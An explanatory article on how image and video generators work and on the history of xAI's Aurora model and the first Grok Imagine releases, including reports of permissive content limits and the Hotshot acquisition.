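# xAI's image and video generators from Aurora to Grok Imagine 1.0

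## How image and video generators work and how they are compared

xAI is an artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 with eleven researchers. Its main product is Grok, a chatbot that also makes pictures and short videos. Grok first appeared in November 2023 on X, the social network formerly known as Twitter. In March 2025 xAI bought X, so one company now owned both the generator and a place to post what came out of it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, and the name has changed twice since then. In July the business became SpaceXAI. In October, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk agreed to a further change after President Trump pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". By the end of that month the company's legal terms gave its name as SpaceX Super Intelligence.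 Aurora, its first image generator, and Grok Imagine 1.0, its video generator of February 2026, both date from its time as xAI.

xAI has published little about how these generators work. One outside account comes from Ethan He, an engineer who worked on Nvidia's Cosmos video models, joined xAI in mid-2025, helped build Grok Imagine and has since left. In an interview, Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next*, Ethan He went through the usual way of building an image or video model. Asked how xAI had gone about it, Ethan He declined to comment and took examples from Cosmos, which Nvidia had documented in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025). So the interview is good evidence of common practice in the field and poor evidence of what xAI did in particular.

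### From pixels to latent space

A digital picture is a grid of coloured dots, or pixels. The simplest generator would produce them one by one, but that would take a lot of computation. Ethan He calculates that an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would be a million tokens long if each pixel counted as a token (one of the small units that a model processes). Most current generators are transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so it would have to compare a trillion pairs for a single image.

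The usual remedy is a second network, trained beforehand to compress pictures and restore them with as little loss as possible. Its encoder turns each patch of the picture into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such lists back into pixels. The common type is called a variational autoencoder, or VAE, and the compressed form is called the latent space. The generator works in this space, and the decoder converts the result to pixels only at the end. In Ethan He's example, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels becomes one list of 16 or 48 numbers. The million-pixel image then needs only about 3,900 tokens, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of about 65,000.

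Image generators commonly work in latent space, which saves compute, but good ones can work without it. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Image Generators with Better Representations* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator trained without a compressor, on patches of the raw picture, at resolutions up to 1,024 pixels. Ethan He called it impossible to train a transformer on raw pixels, which is fair if every pixel is its own token.

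Video can be compressed in time as well as in height and width, because neighbouring frames mostly repeat each other. Ethan He described a compressor that shrinks a clip eightfold in height, eightfold in width and fourfold in time. *Wan* (2025), the paper on Alibaba's open video model, gives the same figures. *Which Pretraining Paradigm Better Serves Spatial Intelligence?* (2026) explains that Wan's encoder keeps the first frame separate and merges the rest in groups of four, so 81 frames become 1 + 80/4 = 21 steps. Keeping the first frame separate lets this kind of compressor treat a still picture as a one-frame video, so engineers can train on pictures and clips together.

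A latent space has to be easy to learn from as well as small. MP4 already compresses video very well, but Ethan He said that when engineers tried using it, it was extremely hard for generators to learn from its codes.

Stronger compression also loses more detail. In Nvidia's tests for Cosmos, a compressor with Wan's ratios restored one set of videos with a fidelity of 32.8 decibels, a standard measure of closeness to the original on which higher is better. At 8 × 16 × 16 (time, height, width), fidelity fell to 27.6 decibels. Merging frames also adds a delay, because a model that works in groups of four frames cannot respond to a user after each frame.

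Even after compression, a video clip contains many tokens. The larger training clips for the Cosmos diffusion models had 121 frames, about five seconds, at 1280 by 704 pixels. The compressor divided all three dimensions by eight and the generator grouped the result into two-by-two squares, which left 80 × 44 × 16 = 56,320 tokens. Ethan He estimated that fifty seconds would take about half a million. The number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the clip, but the number of pairs of tokens to compare grows with the square of the length, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. Going from 480p to 720p (854 by 480 pixels to 1280 by 720) multiplies the tokens by 2.25 and the comparisons by about five.

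### Token by token

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token from all the tokens so far and adding it to the text. An autoregressive image generator does the same with pieces of a picture. The pieces have to come from a fixed list, so the compressor rounds its numbers to a few allowed values. In Cosmos, each token consists of six numbers, three with eight possible values and three with five, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 64,000 possible tokens.

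During training, the network receives real pictures or clips in this form. At every position it assigns a probability to each of the 64,000 candidates, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate a new picture or clip, the network uses the prompt to compute probabilities for the first position, and the program draws one token at random according to them. The network then predicts the second position from the prompt and the first token, and so on until the grid is full. Finally, the decoder turns the grid into pixels.

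This approach lets engineers reuse nearly everything they have learned about training and speeding up language models, but it is slow and its output is less sharp. In the basic method, each token needs its own pass through the network, and a Cosmos model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) made 10,240 passes for a short test clip. An add-on that predicts several tokens ahead cut this to about 1,800. The rounding loses detail. At Wan's compression ratios, the version of Nvidia's compressor that rounds its output scored 28.8 decibels, compared with 32.8 for the unrounded version in the same test.

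### Out of noise

A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. Its training starts from a real picture in latent form and a field of random noise of the same size. In the variant that Liu and colleagues used, known as flow matching, the program blends the two:

mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

Here t is a number between 0 and 1 that the program picks anew each time. At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption, and predicts the difference between the noise and the picture. In effect, it learns how to get from any level of noise back to a clean image that fits the caption.

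Generation starts at t = 1 with pure noise. The network predicts the direction, and the program takes a small step the opposite way, towards the picture, then feeds the slightly cleaner result back into the network. The first steps set the broad layout, because only coarse shapes can show through heavy noise, and later steps bring out texture. At t = 0 the decoder produces the pixels. Ethan He put the usual number of steps at about 100 for flow matching and as many as 1,000 for other diffusion models. Commercial services use only a handful because of step distillation, which is covered with Grok Imagine 0.9.

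Each step can revise every part of the picture, whereas a basic autoregressive model can't change a token after generating it. But the network must process the entire clip at every step.

Many diffusion systems also have a setting that controls how closely the output follows the prompt. The program runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Nvidia's engineers found that Cosmos made good still images even with this setting off, but that video needed a high value. They attributed this to a shortage of video data as good as their image data.

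The same network can generate video from a text prompt alone or animate a still image. For image-to-video, the Cosmos engineers put the given frame at the start of the clip, marked it as given, and scored the network only on the frames it had to generate.

### Joining a language model to a diffusion model

Autoregressive models share the strengths of language models, and diffusion models draw well, so developers have combined them in several ways. In the loosest combination, a separate language model writes a better prompt for the diffusion model. *Kelix Technical Report* (2026) describes a closer combination, in which a language model processes the request token by token and its internal states, rather than words, guide a diffusion model that draws the image.

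Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a single network that predicts text one token at a time and makes images by diffusion. A text token can use information only from the tokens before it, while an image token can also use information from the rest of the same image, including parts that come later in the sequence.

Nvidia combined autoregression and diffusion to fix blurring. Its autoregressive Cosmos models compressed video so heavily that their output could be blurry, so the engineers retrained one of their diffusion models to redraw the clip from the coarse tokens.

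*Know, then Draw* (2026) compared three kinds of token that the autoregressive half could learn once it no longer has to draw. The final pictures did not reliably improve when the tokens allowed a more faithful reconstruction of the image, or when the autoregressive half drew better on its own. The largest gain came from switching to tokens that carry meaning, and even a kind that no decoder could turn back into a picture worked well. These results suggest that the autoregressive half should determine what is in the image and leave how it looks to the other half.

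xAI described Aurora as autoregressive. About its later models Ethan He gave nothing away. One of the interviewers at Latent Space guessed that Grok's image generator was not a language model with a diffusion part on the end, and Ethan He answered that this was something to stay silent on. The guess remains a guess.

### Mixture of experts

xAI also called Aurora a mixture of experts. The term describes how a network spends its computation, and it is independent of the choice between tokens and noise. In an ordinary, "dense" network every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture of experts replaces some layers with a set of smaller networks, the experts, and a router. For each token the router scores all the experts and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, each weighted by its score, and many designs include one or more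 shared experts that every token uses. Since the number of experts per token stays fixed, engineers can enlarge the whole network while the work per token hardly grows.

HunyuanImage 3.0 has 64 experts in such a layer and uses eight of them, plus a shared one, for each token. About 13 billion of its 80 billion parameters, or one in six, are active at a time. Liu and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that leading language models activated as little as 3 to 10% of their parameters, while most of the best image and video generators were still dense.

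They also looked into why. Going from 256 to 1,024 experts changed a standard score of image quality by less than 1%. When they trained the generator to match its internal features to those of an existing image-recognition network, the same increase improved the score by 7 to 23%, depending on the network. Their explanation is that a generator trained only to remove noise learns little about what its pictures contain, so the experts have little to specialise in. If that is right, a mixture of experts can be expected to improve an image model less than a language model, at least without such additional training.

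### Captions and prompts

A generator learns what words mean from images or videos paired with text, but the web has few good pairs. Ethan He gives the example of a video of mountains titled "I'm so happy today". Developers therefore use a vision-language model, which is a language model that also takes in images, to write new captions for everything. That model has to be taught first, and for Cosmos, human labellers did this. They were told to describe a video so fully that a blind person could reconstruct the scene in their head.

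After that, machines can write captions in bulk. Nvidia's Cosmos paper describes a captioning model with 13 billion parameters that received eight frames from each clip and wrote an average of 97 words. The training set had about 100 million clips. Tencent's captions for HunyuanImage 3.0 range from about 30 to 1,000 words, in English and Chinese. Tencent used one helper program to read any lettering in the picture and another to identify landmarks, brands and characters, because captioning models at the time were weak at both.

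Developers usually build the image model first, partly because of captions. Training on a billion captioned pictures takes far less compute than training on a billion captioned clips, since each clip contains many more tokens. Videos also need more storage. Ethan He estimates that a billion videos at five megabytes each fill five petabytes, and that their compressed versions take up about as much again. A model trained only on, say, ten million videos would see too little language to understand what people ask for, and starting from an image model avoids this problem. Cosmos followed the rule more loosely, training on alternating batches of pictures and clips, with short, low-resolution clips first and longer 720p clips later. Grok Imagine therefore likely started from some image model, though this doesn't show that xAI built it on Aurora.

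Training on long captions causes a problem when users type only a few words. Ethan He called the diffusion models "kinda dumb" in this respect. If asked for a cat, one may produce a motionless cat against a white background because the prompt didn't mention a setting or movement. To solve this, a language model called a prompt rewriter expands the user's request into the kind of description the generator was trained on.

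For Cosmos, Nvidia adapted a language model with 12 billion parameters to rewrite users' prompts. It was larger than the smaller of Nvidia's two text-to-video models, which had seven billion. To make training examples, the engineers used a vision-language model to write short versions of existing long captions, then trained the rewriter to turn each short version into the long one. The rewriter had to keep the user's characters, actions and intent, match the captions in length and style, and add visual detail.

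Ethan He recalled prompting Cosmos for a happy sheep. The result looked like computer graphics without prompt rewriting and beautiful with it, although nobody had trained the rewriter and Cosmos together. Ethan He concluded from experiences like this that most recent progress in image and video generation comes from language models. One example is weak evidence for that claim, and one of the interviewers called it an extreme view. Still, when a product gets better at following prompts, the improvement may come entirely from the rewriter, and users who see only their own prompt and the resulting clip can't tell whether it did.

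### Blind votes and the Elo scale

The best-known public rankings of these products rely on people's taste, because a prompt like "a cat on a skateboard" has no correct answer. A website, known in the trade as an arena, shows a visitor two outputs for the same prompt side by side, and reveals the makers' names only after the visitor picks the better one. Hiding the names keeps brand loyalty from influencing the vote, and choosing between two outputs is easier than scoring either one out of ten.

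To turn many such votes into one number per model, arenas borrow the scale that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. If model A has a rating d points above model B, the share of votes that A should win against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A generator with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) is about 0.64. A 20-point lead corresponds to 53%, a difference few people would notice in use, and a 200-point lead corresponds to 76%.

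In the chess version, ratings change after every game. The winner gains K × (1 − E) points, where K is a constant and E is the share of games the winner was expected to win, and the loser gives up the same number. If K is 32, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points for a win, while the underdog would gain about 20. Some arenas instead calculate all the ratings at once from the full record of votes, but a given gap in points still corresponds to the same expected share of wins.

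Only the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change any prediction, so scores from different arenas cannot be compared. Small differences can also be due to chance. If two equally good models are compared 1,000 times, the result will often be two or three percentage points away from an even split, and a three-point shift in the vote corresponds to about 20 rating points.

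Visitors also vote on the whole product. A visitor who prefers one clip may be responding to the diffusion model, the rewriter or a flattering default style, and may well choose the prettier clip over the one that followed the prompt. Price and latency (the wait between sending a request and receiving the clip) normally don't affect the vote, so anyone comparing generators has to measure them separately.

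## Aurora, xAI's first image generator (December 2024)

Grok could make pictures almost four months before xAI had its own image generator. On 13 August 2024, xAI released Grok-2, a new version of the language model behind the chatbot, to paying subscribers on X. Notebookcheck's *xAI releases Grok-2 and Grok-2 mini beta AI LLMs on 𝕏* includes the full text of the announcement, in which xAI wrote that it was "experimenting" with FLUX.1, an image model from Black Forest Labs. Former Stability AI employees had founded Black Forest Labs in Germany that year, and FLUX.1 had been out for less than two weeks. Some later reports, such as Channel 8's *X Launches Aurora*, say Grok gained image generation in October, but xAI's announcement shows that it did so in August.

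FLUX.1 is a diffusion model. VentureBeat compared the arrangement to ChatGPT's use of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator at the time, in which the user asks the chatbot for a picture in ordinary language and a separate model draws it. VentureBeat also noted that Midjourney, DALL-E 3 and Microsoft Designer had rules against compromising pictures of public figures, while Grok readily made them of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump, then candidates for president. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk's AI Image Generator Will Make Pictures of Almost Anything* (2024) listed pictures of Barack Obama taking cocaine and Mickey Mouse on a killing spree among users' early results. Fortune (2024) thought the lack of limits was central to the product's appeal, judging by the posts of Musk's fans.

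### Three days in December

On 7 December 2024, "Grok 2 + Aurora (beta)" appeared in Grok's menu of models. xAI had not announced it. X had just opened Grok to non-paying users, with a limit of ten messages every two hours according to TestingCatalog, a site that tracks new features in AI products. When a user posted Aurora's pictures of Tesla's Cybertruck, Musk replied that Aurora was xAI's "internal image generation system", still in beta, and would improve quickly.

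TestingCatalog reported that the option disappeared the same day, and Tom's Guide's *xAI launches and then pulls Aurora image generator in Grok* (2024) reported that it was available for a few hours. But YugaTech's *X Introduces Aurora Image Generator for Grok* reported that only some users lost it. Engadget's *Grok's new 'Aurora' image generator is back, and rolling out to everyone* (2024) reported that the menu offered "Grok 2 + Flux (beta)" in its place by Sunday afternoon.

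On Monday 9 December, xAI formally announced Aurora in *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024). The model was now available on X in some countries, and xAI planned to release it to all users within a week.

xAI gave no reason for the interruption. Engadget suspected that someone had switched Aurora on too early, and TestingCatalog mentioned speculation about a deliberate test. Tom's Guide suggested that the developers wanted time to add safeguards, because Aurora drew real people so well. That guess fits poorly with Monday's announcement, which advertised exactly this ability. One of the sample pictures showed Musk as a character in the cartoon *Rick and Morty*.

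### Doubts about who had trained it

During the weekend, outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had trained Aurora itself. Tom's Guide suggested that Aurora might be built on FLUX, like the image generator Mystic. The Decoder's *xAI's Aurora image model becomes official, built from scratch* (2024) had raised the same question in its first report, but also quoted X employee Chris Park calling the model "brand new".

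xAI wrote in its announcement that it had trained Aurora on billions of examples and that the model was autoregressive. The second claim is stronger evidence that Aurora was not adapted from FLUX, which is a diffusion model. Adapting a diffusion model normally means training it further in the same way, which produces another diffusion model. If xAI's description is accurate, Aurora is not a lightly altered FLUX.

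The Decoder reported that xAI had confirmed a model "built from the ground up", but xAI did not use that phrase in its announcement. Nor did it specify whether it began training with an untrained network or with one of its existing language models. xAI released neither the model nor a technical paper with the announcement, so the whole account relied on the company's word.

### What the technical description means

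xAI described Aurora's design in one sentence. It was an autoregressive mixture of experts, "trained to predict the next token from interleaved text and image data". The announcement claimed that Aurora was good at photorealism, at following instructions, and at rendering text, logos, real-world subjects and portraits. It didn't explain how the design led to those strengths, but the way such networks work suggests some of the connections.

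In interleaved data, words and pictures alternate within a single training example, as they do on a web page with photos between paragraphs. Once a compressor has turned the pictures into tokens, the network can learn to continue the sequence, whether the next item is part of a word or part of a picture.

This arrangement suits editing because the network can take the user's picture as tokens, followed by the instruction as text, and continue with the tokens of a new picture. The original FLUX.1 models made pictures from text alone, so editing was a new capability. In xAI's demonstration, the instruction was "Make the cat anime style". However, the network has to redraw everything, including the parts the user wanted to keep, so a face or a background can come out slightly different.

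Web pages should also help a network learn famous faces, brands and buildings, because the text near a picture often names them. A caption such as "a man at a podium" doesn't identify the man, but a news article usually does. However, web text often describes pictures poorly, and xAI did not disclose whether, like Nvidia and Tencent, it used AI to write new captions.

The token-by-token method is plausibly good at lettering. If the user asks for a sign with certain words on it, the network can base each new piece of the sign on both those words and the letters it has already drawn, because both stay in the sequence. One of xAI's samples was a comic panel whose speech bubble had to contain "Make it happen, yesterday." Diffusion models such as FLUX can also learn to draw legible text, so good lettering alone wouldn't show that the choice of method mattered.

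The method is slow. Suppose a compressor turns each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into one token. A picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels then has 64 × 64 = 4,096 tokens, and the basic method needs one pass through the network for each. Ethan He gave a figure of a hundred or so steps for flow matching, the kind of diffusion that FLUX uses. The difference in time is smaller than these counts suggest, since each pass computes only one new token while each diffusion step processes the entire picture. Still, the passes have to happen in order. An early mistake also stays in the picture. xAI didn't disclose how many tokens Aurora used per picture or whether it had a way around either problem.

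The mixture of experts should give the network more room to store what particular people and logos look like, with little extra computation. But the machines that run the model must hold all the experts in memory at once. Liu and colleagues later found that extra experts did little for a diffusion model unless its training also taught it what pictures contain. Their result may not apply to Aurora, which learned from text and pictures together and predicted tokens instead of removing noise.

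The description of Aurora's training data as "billions of examples from the internet" is ambiguous, because an example could be a captioned photo or a whole web page with ten pictures. xAI did not name the sites, state whether posts on X were among them, or mention permission from the owners of the pictures. It also left out the number of parameters and experts, the computing power used and any test scores. Tencent's report on HunyuanImage 3.0, a comparable 2025 model that combines text and image generation, gives the number of parameters and experts, and how many are active for each token.

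xAI offered pictures as evidence instead. It showed about twenty samples and set some of Aurora's results beside those of Google's Imagen 3, FLUX.1 Pro, Ideogram 2.0 and DALL-E 3, for prompts such as "Cybertruck under an aurora". Data Phoenix, a newsletter, remarked that xAI was "not keen on sharing the specifics" of the training, yet accepted that the selected pictures verified the claims. They can't do that, because a company chooses its best results for such a page and readers never learn how many attempts it discarded. One comparison measured something else altogether. As The Decoder described it, the prompt asked for Elon Musk, and Imagen and DALL-E refused. Their refusals reflect Google's and OpenAI's rules about real people and are no evidence about how well either model draws.

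xAI was early with this approach among makers of large commercial chatbots. OpenAI's GPT Image 1, which reached developers in 2025 after becoming very popular in ChatGPT, was autoregressive too, according to *New Image Generator for OpenAI API*. OpenAI didn't disclose the details of its design either.

### What early users found

Most early testers liked the realism. Tom's Guide found pictures of people and animals almost indistinguishable from photographs and rated Aurora as equal to the generators Mystic and Recraft. It called the likenesses of Musk, Trump and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, perfect. TestingCatalog compared Aurora with FLUX, the model it was replacing, and found that Aurora matched or slightly beat FLUX on some prompts but did worse on others.

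Aurora had trouble with hands. Kocpc, a Taiwanese technology site, noticed malformed hands in images that users were sharing, and Channel 8 mentioned people with missing fingers and objects that blended into each other. Diffusion models of the time had the same trouble with hands, so these errors are little evidence of a problem specific to the token-by-token method.

This evidence is thin because the testers had a few hours with the model and reported impressions, without counting successes and failures over a fixed set of prompts. Their reports also overlap. Engadget and Kocpc both embedded the same user's thread, which opened with the actors Ray Romano and Adam Sandler in a sitcom, and several outlets repeated the findings of a single test by the news site TechCrunch.

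In that test, Aurora drew a bloodied Donald Trump on request but would not produce nudes. Other users got it to draw copyrighted characters, including Mickey Mouse boxing Nintendo's Luigi. Engadget found Aurora much like Grok's previous generator in this respect. xAI had replaced FLUX but kept roughly the same limits, which suggests that the permissive results of August reflected xAI's own policy rather than a peculiarity of FLUX. The refusal of nudity did not last in later versions of the product, as a later section describes.

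Blind votes would be better evidence of quality than first impressions, but scores for Aurora are hard to find. LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025) ranked 35 models on 12 December 2025 from about 3.8 million votes. Google and Black Forest Labs each held three of the top eight places, Tencent and ByteDance each held one, and xAI held none. Aurora was a year old by then, so its absence from the top eight is weak evidence of how it compared with FLUX and DALL-E 3 at its release. A newer xAI model, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 from August 2026, reached fourth place in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*.

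### Aurora for developers

According to xAI's *Release Notes*, the company added an image generation model on 19 March 2025 to its API, which lets other companies' software use its models for a fee. Cyber Daily's *xAI adds new image generation capabilities in API* (2025) gave the model's name as grok-2-image-1212 and its price as $0.07 per picture. Developers could request up to ten JPG pictures per prompt but could not control their size, quality or style.

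At $0.07 per image, the price was fairly high. Business Today's *Elon Musk's xAI expands developer tools with groundbreaking image generation API* compared it with $0.03 for Imagen 3, $0.08 for Ideogram and $0.05 for FLUX, the model xAI had just replaced. Voice of Nigeria's *xAI Announces Image Generation to Its API* reported a limit of five requests per second, or at most fifty images.

xAI did not use the name Aurora for this model in its log. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, states that Grok 2 Image runs on Aurora, but its article also dates the model to August 2024, when Grok was still using FLUX, so it isn't a reliable witness. The number in the name is a better clue. On 14 December 2024 xAI released two language models whose names also ended in 1212, which looks like a date, 12 December, three days after the Aurora announcement. It is therefore likely that developers were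 buying Aurora or a close relative of it.

Apidog's *Image Generations*, a copy of xAI's guide from April 2025, explains that a chat model rewrote every API prompt before it reached the image model, and that the developer received the new version along with the picture. In the guide's example, the prompt "A cat in a tree" grew from five words to 85. The new version described a gray cat with green eyes on a thick branch in a suburban backyard, with a gentle breeze in its fur, and specified a "3D render", although the user had not requested any style.

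That example matters for testing xAI's claim that Aurora followed instructions precisely. If a developer wanted a photograph and got a computer-generated look, the cause would have been the chat model's rewrite of the prompt. A rich, well-composed scene might also owe much to the 80 words that the user never wrote. Any test through the API therefore measured the two models together, though developers could read the rewritten prompt and judge where an error came from.

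The API did not support editing. In December 2024 xAI had promised to bring editing to users on X "soon", but four months later its developer guide still described text-only requests. Users on X did get the ability to edit uploaded pictures, and by late December 2025 many were using it on photographs of real people. A later section covers the consequences. xAI's current developer guide, *Image & Video Overview*, lists editing with up to five reference pictures as a standard function of Grok Imagine Image 2.0, at $0.04 per picture.

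### The reported retirement

The trade publication ETCentric wrote in *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, 'Spicy' Mode* (8 August 2025) that xAI had retired Aurora in May after a string of offensive posts. It named no source for this.

xAI's own log doesn't support the claim. For May 2025 it has two entries, one about live search and one about savings on repeated prompts, and neither concerns images. This is only moderate evidence against a retirement. The log covers the API and not the app on X, and although xAI recorded the retirement of several models there in 2026, it listed none at all in 2025.

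Other pages give clearer evidence that Aurora stayed in use longer. AI/ML API's *Grok 2 Image*, documentation from a company that resells access to models, describes grok-2-image as xAI's flagship image model "as of summer 2025". *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, still names Aurora as the generator paired with Grok in late December 2025. The article may have used the latest model name that xAI had made public, so the reseller's page is stronger evidence, provided that grok-2-image was Aurora.

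xAI may have stopped using the name Aurora while keeping the model in use. The company had introduced Aurora as a code name, and Musk suggested at the release that xAI would drop it and treat the generator as part of Grok, as Tech.co's *Musk Shows Off X's New AI Aurora Image Generator…with Memes* reported. Outsiders could easily have concluded that the model was gone too. Everypixel Journal's *Grok Imagine* describes Aurora as the engine of the later product, a claim that the section on version 0.9 discusses.

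The clearest change in xAI's log is on 28 January 2026, when the company announced "a revamped Image Generation" for developers and its first video model on the API. The Aurora announcement is still online, with a banner directing readers to the Grok Imagine API. Neither page gives a date when xAI stopped using Aurora.

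## The purchase of Hotshot and the first Grok Imagine (March to September 2025)

Aurora made only still images. In January 2025 Musk reportedly said that xAI would release a video model within a few months, and on 17 March xAI bought Hotshot, a start-up that had already built three video models. SiliconANGLE's *XAI acquires AI video generation startup Hotshot* (2025) noted that the announcement gave no financial terms. ETCentric's *With Hotshot Purchase, xAI to Bring Generative Video to Grok* (2025) quoted Musk as saying, "Cool AI video coming soon!" xAI's customers did not get video generation until August, and their clips were shorter than those Hotshot had offered a year earlier.

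### Hotshot and its three models

Hotshot was a small San Francisco company legally named Natural Synthetics. Aakash Sastry, John Mullan and Duncan Crawbuck launched it in 2023 with an app for making and editing photos, which they later dropped to work on video. Their first video model, Hotshot-XL, made one-second clips at eight frames per second. The second, ACT 1, made three-second clips at the same rate. The third, also called Hotshot, came out in August 2024. VentureBeat reported that it made clips of up to ten seconds at 720p.

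Hotshot put a lot of work into captions. It explained on its page for ACT 1 that models trained on public collections of captioned video hadn't learned about many of the people, places and characters users cared about, so its engineers trained their own captioning model to mention such things in everyday language.

Hotshot did this again on a larger scale for its third model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hotshot debuts new AI model for generating video clips* (2024). The team collected 600 million video clips and a billion still images, which are much easier to find. They trained an existing captioning model further on 300,000 clips that people had captioned by hand, then used it to caption the rest. They also built a compressor that shrank the videos in both space and time. Then they trained the generator for four months.

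Reports differ on Hotshot's training data and chips. Best of AI's *How a 4 Person Team Built Sora* (2024), a summary of Hotshot's own post, gives 200 million captioned videos instead of 600 million clips. Both could be right, since one video can be cut into several clips. In its report on the purchase, SiliconANGLE said Hotshot trained on several thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips, but in 2024 it named the newer H100. The H100 is almost certainly correct, because VentureBeat quoted Hotshot's engineers complaining that their H100s "fail regularly".

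Four people did all this, which was impressive, but the results were mixed. According to Best of AI's summary, users in Hotshot's evaluations preferred its clips to those of other public models 70% of the time. When VentureBeat asked for a unicorn riding through Paris, the model produced a fairly convincing horse, but VentureBeat found less detail than in some competing products.

Hotshot stopped making new videos for its customers on 14 March 2025, three days before the announcement, and gave them until the end of the month to download their old ones. Sastry wrote that the team would continue its work using Colossus, xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, which then had about 200,000 Nvidia chips.

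It isn't clear how much of Hotshot's technology went into Grok Imagine. Ethan He told Latent Space that xAI had no infrastructure, data or model when its video project began in mid-2025. That counts against the idea that Grok Imagine was Hotshot's model under a new name, and suggests that xAI had mainly bought people who knew how to build a video model. But Ethan He also called version 0.9 the first model, and it came out in October, two months after xAI started selling video clips. His account therefore doesn't explain what produced the clips in August. xAI attributed them to Aurora, a claim the next section examines.

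xAI announced ten-second clips at 720p on 2 February 2026, as TechSpot (2026) reported, almost a year and a half after Hotshot had offered the same length and size. This doesn't mean that xAI's engineers took that long to catch up. Hotshot's free service allowed each user two videos a day, whereas xAI wanted to give a large number of people a clip within seconds, and short, small clips make that much easier.

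### "AI Vine"

On 24 July 2025, Musk posted, "We're bringing back Vine, but in AI form". Vine was Twitter's app for six-second videos, which it shut down in 2017. An xAI employee replied that Grok's videos could also be up to six seconds long.

Four days later Musk posted a sample clip and said xAI was "working out the bugs". Social Media Today (2025) found a screen in the Grok app inviting users to join a waitlist for "the fastest image and video generation experience". Grok's own X account made the formal announcement on Monday 28 July, US time, though Gülen (2025), in *Grok video generator is coming, with a “spicy mode”*, reproduced the post with the date 29 July. The account promised "instant videos with sound from text prompts" and told people to subscribe to SuperGrok, xAI's $30-a-month plan, and join the waitlist for early access in October.

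xAI released Grok Imagine to paying users that same weekend, on 2 and 3 August, though many reporters took October as the release date, including Burga (2025) in *Elon Musk’s Grok Will Soon Allow Users to Make AI Videos*. This first version, later known as 0.1, ran in the iPhone app for subscribers to SuperGrok or to Premium+, a $35 plan from X. Android users got it on Monday 4 August, but only if they had SuperGrok Heavy, a higher tier.

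About a week later, xAI made the tool free in the United States for a limited time. X also added a "Make video with Grok" button to still images in its app, so people could animate a picture where they found it. Social Media Today said TikTok and YouTube already had similar features, but thought that easy access within X could persuade many people to try xAI's tool.

The comparison with Vine was mostly about length and sharing. Musk said that the best clips would get their own feed in the app. He also said that X would restore Vine's video archive. Social Media Today objected that this wasn't bringing back Vine, since xAI was launching a video generator much like its competitors'. Schwartz (2025), in *Grok rolls out AI video creator for X with bonus "spicy" mode*, saw something new in how the tool combined making videos with passive scrolling.

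Musk reported 14 million images on one day and more than 20 million the next. *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) adds these up to 34 million in two days. Musk's figures cover images, not videos. The app kept making more images as the user scrolled, so users must have made far fewer deliberate requests.

### First a picture, then a video

Mashable's *We tried Grok Imagine for AI video and images* (2025) described how the tool worked. The user opened the "Imagine" tab and typed or spoke a description. Grok generated a picture with some variations, and scrolling down produced more. To animate a picture, the user tapped it, chose "Make video" and picked one of four modes: Normal, Fun, Custom or Spicy. Grok then made the clip without further input. Spicy mode, covered in a later section, allowed sexual content. Users could also upload a picture from their phone for Grok to animate.

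xAI had promised videos "from text prompts", which was true only in a loose sense. Tom's Guide's *Grok launches AI image generator with a NSFW 'spicy mode'* noted that, unlike Google's Veo 3, Grok Imagine would not make a video from text alone. It always needed a still image first, either from Grok or from the user. The image generator Midjourney worked in the same way.

Generating an image first and then animating it is easier for the developer because the image already settles much of the scene. A text-to-video model has to determine from a sentence who is in the scene, what they look like, where they stand and how the scene is lit, and also generate the motion. An image-to-video model takes most of these details from the first frame and mainly has to predict what happens next. The image model, which was trained on far more captions, handles most of the prompt.

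Failed attempts also take less computing power when they are stills. xAI has not published comparable figures, but Nvidia's Cosmos can serve as an illustration. A five-second Cosmos clip has 56,320 tokens, in 16 time steps of 3,520 each. A single still of the same frame size would need only one time step, so it would have a sixteenth of the tokens and 1/256 of the comparisons between them. A user who rejects ten stills before animating the eleventh has therefore used much less computing power than one who rejects ten videos.

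The drawback is that any mistake in the picture carries over into the video. The first frame also shows nothing beyond its edges, so if the camera turns, the model has to invent what comes into view.

### Length, size and sound

Reports from the first week disagree about how long the clips were. Schwartz said they were around six seconds long. Tom's Guide and Techlomedia's *Elon Musk’s xAI Launches Grok Imagine* (2025) both said 15. Cyber Daily's *Grok’s new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025) also said 15, but its next paragraph described a six-second clip of a lightly dressed angel that Musk had made with the tool.

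Six seconds is the right figure. The xAI employee had given it in July, and both of Musk's clips with a reported length matched it. The best evidence is a post from 13 November 2025, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Grok Imagine Unveils 15-sec Clips As A Tester Posts Game-Like Scenes* (2025), in which Musk wrote that 15-second videos were "coming by next week". Users therefore can't have had them in August. None of the three outlets that gave the longer figure named a source for it or described timing a clip.

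Apart from the link to Vine, xAI had a practical reason to keep clips short, because it advertised the service's speed and longer clips take more computation. A 15-second clip has two and a half times as many tokens as a six-second one and needs about six times as many comparisons between them.

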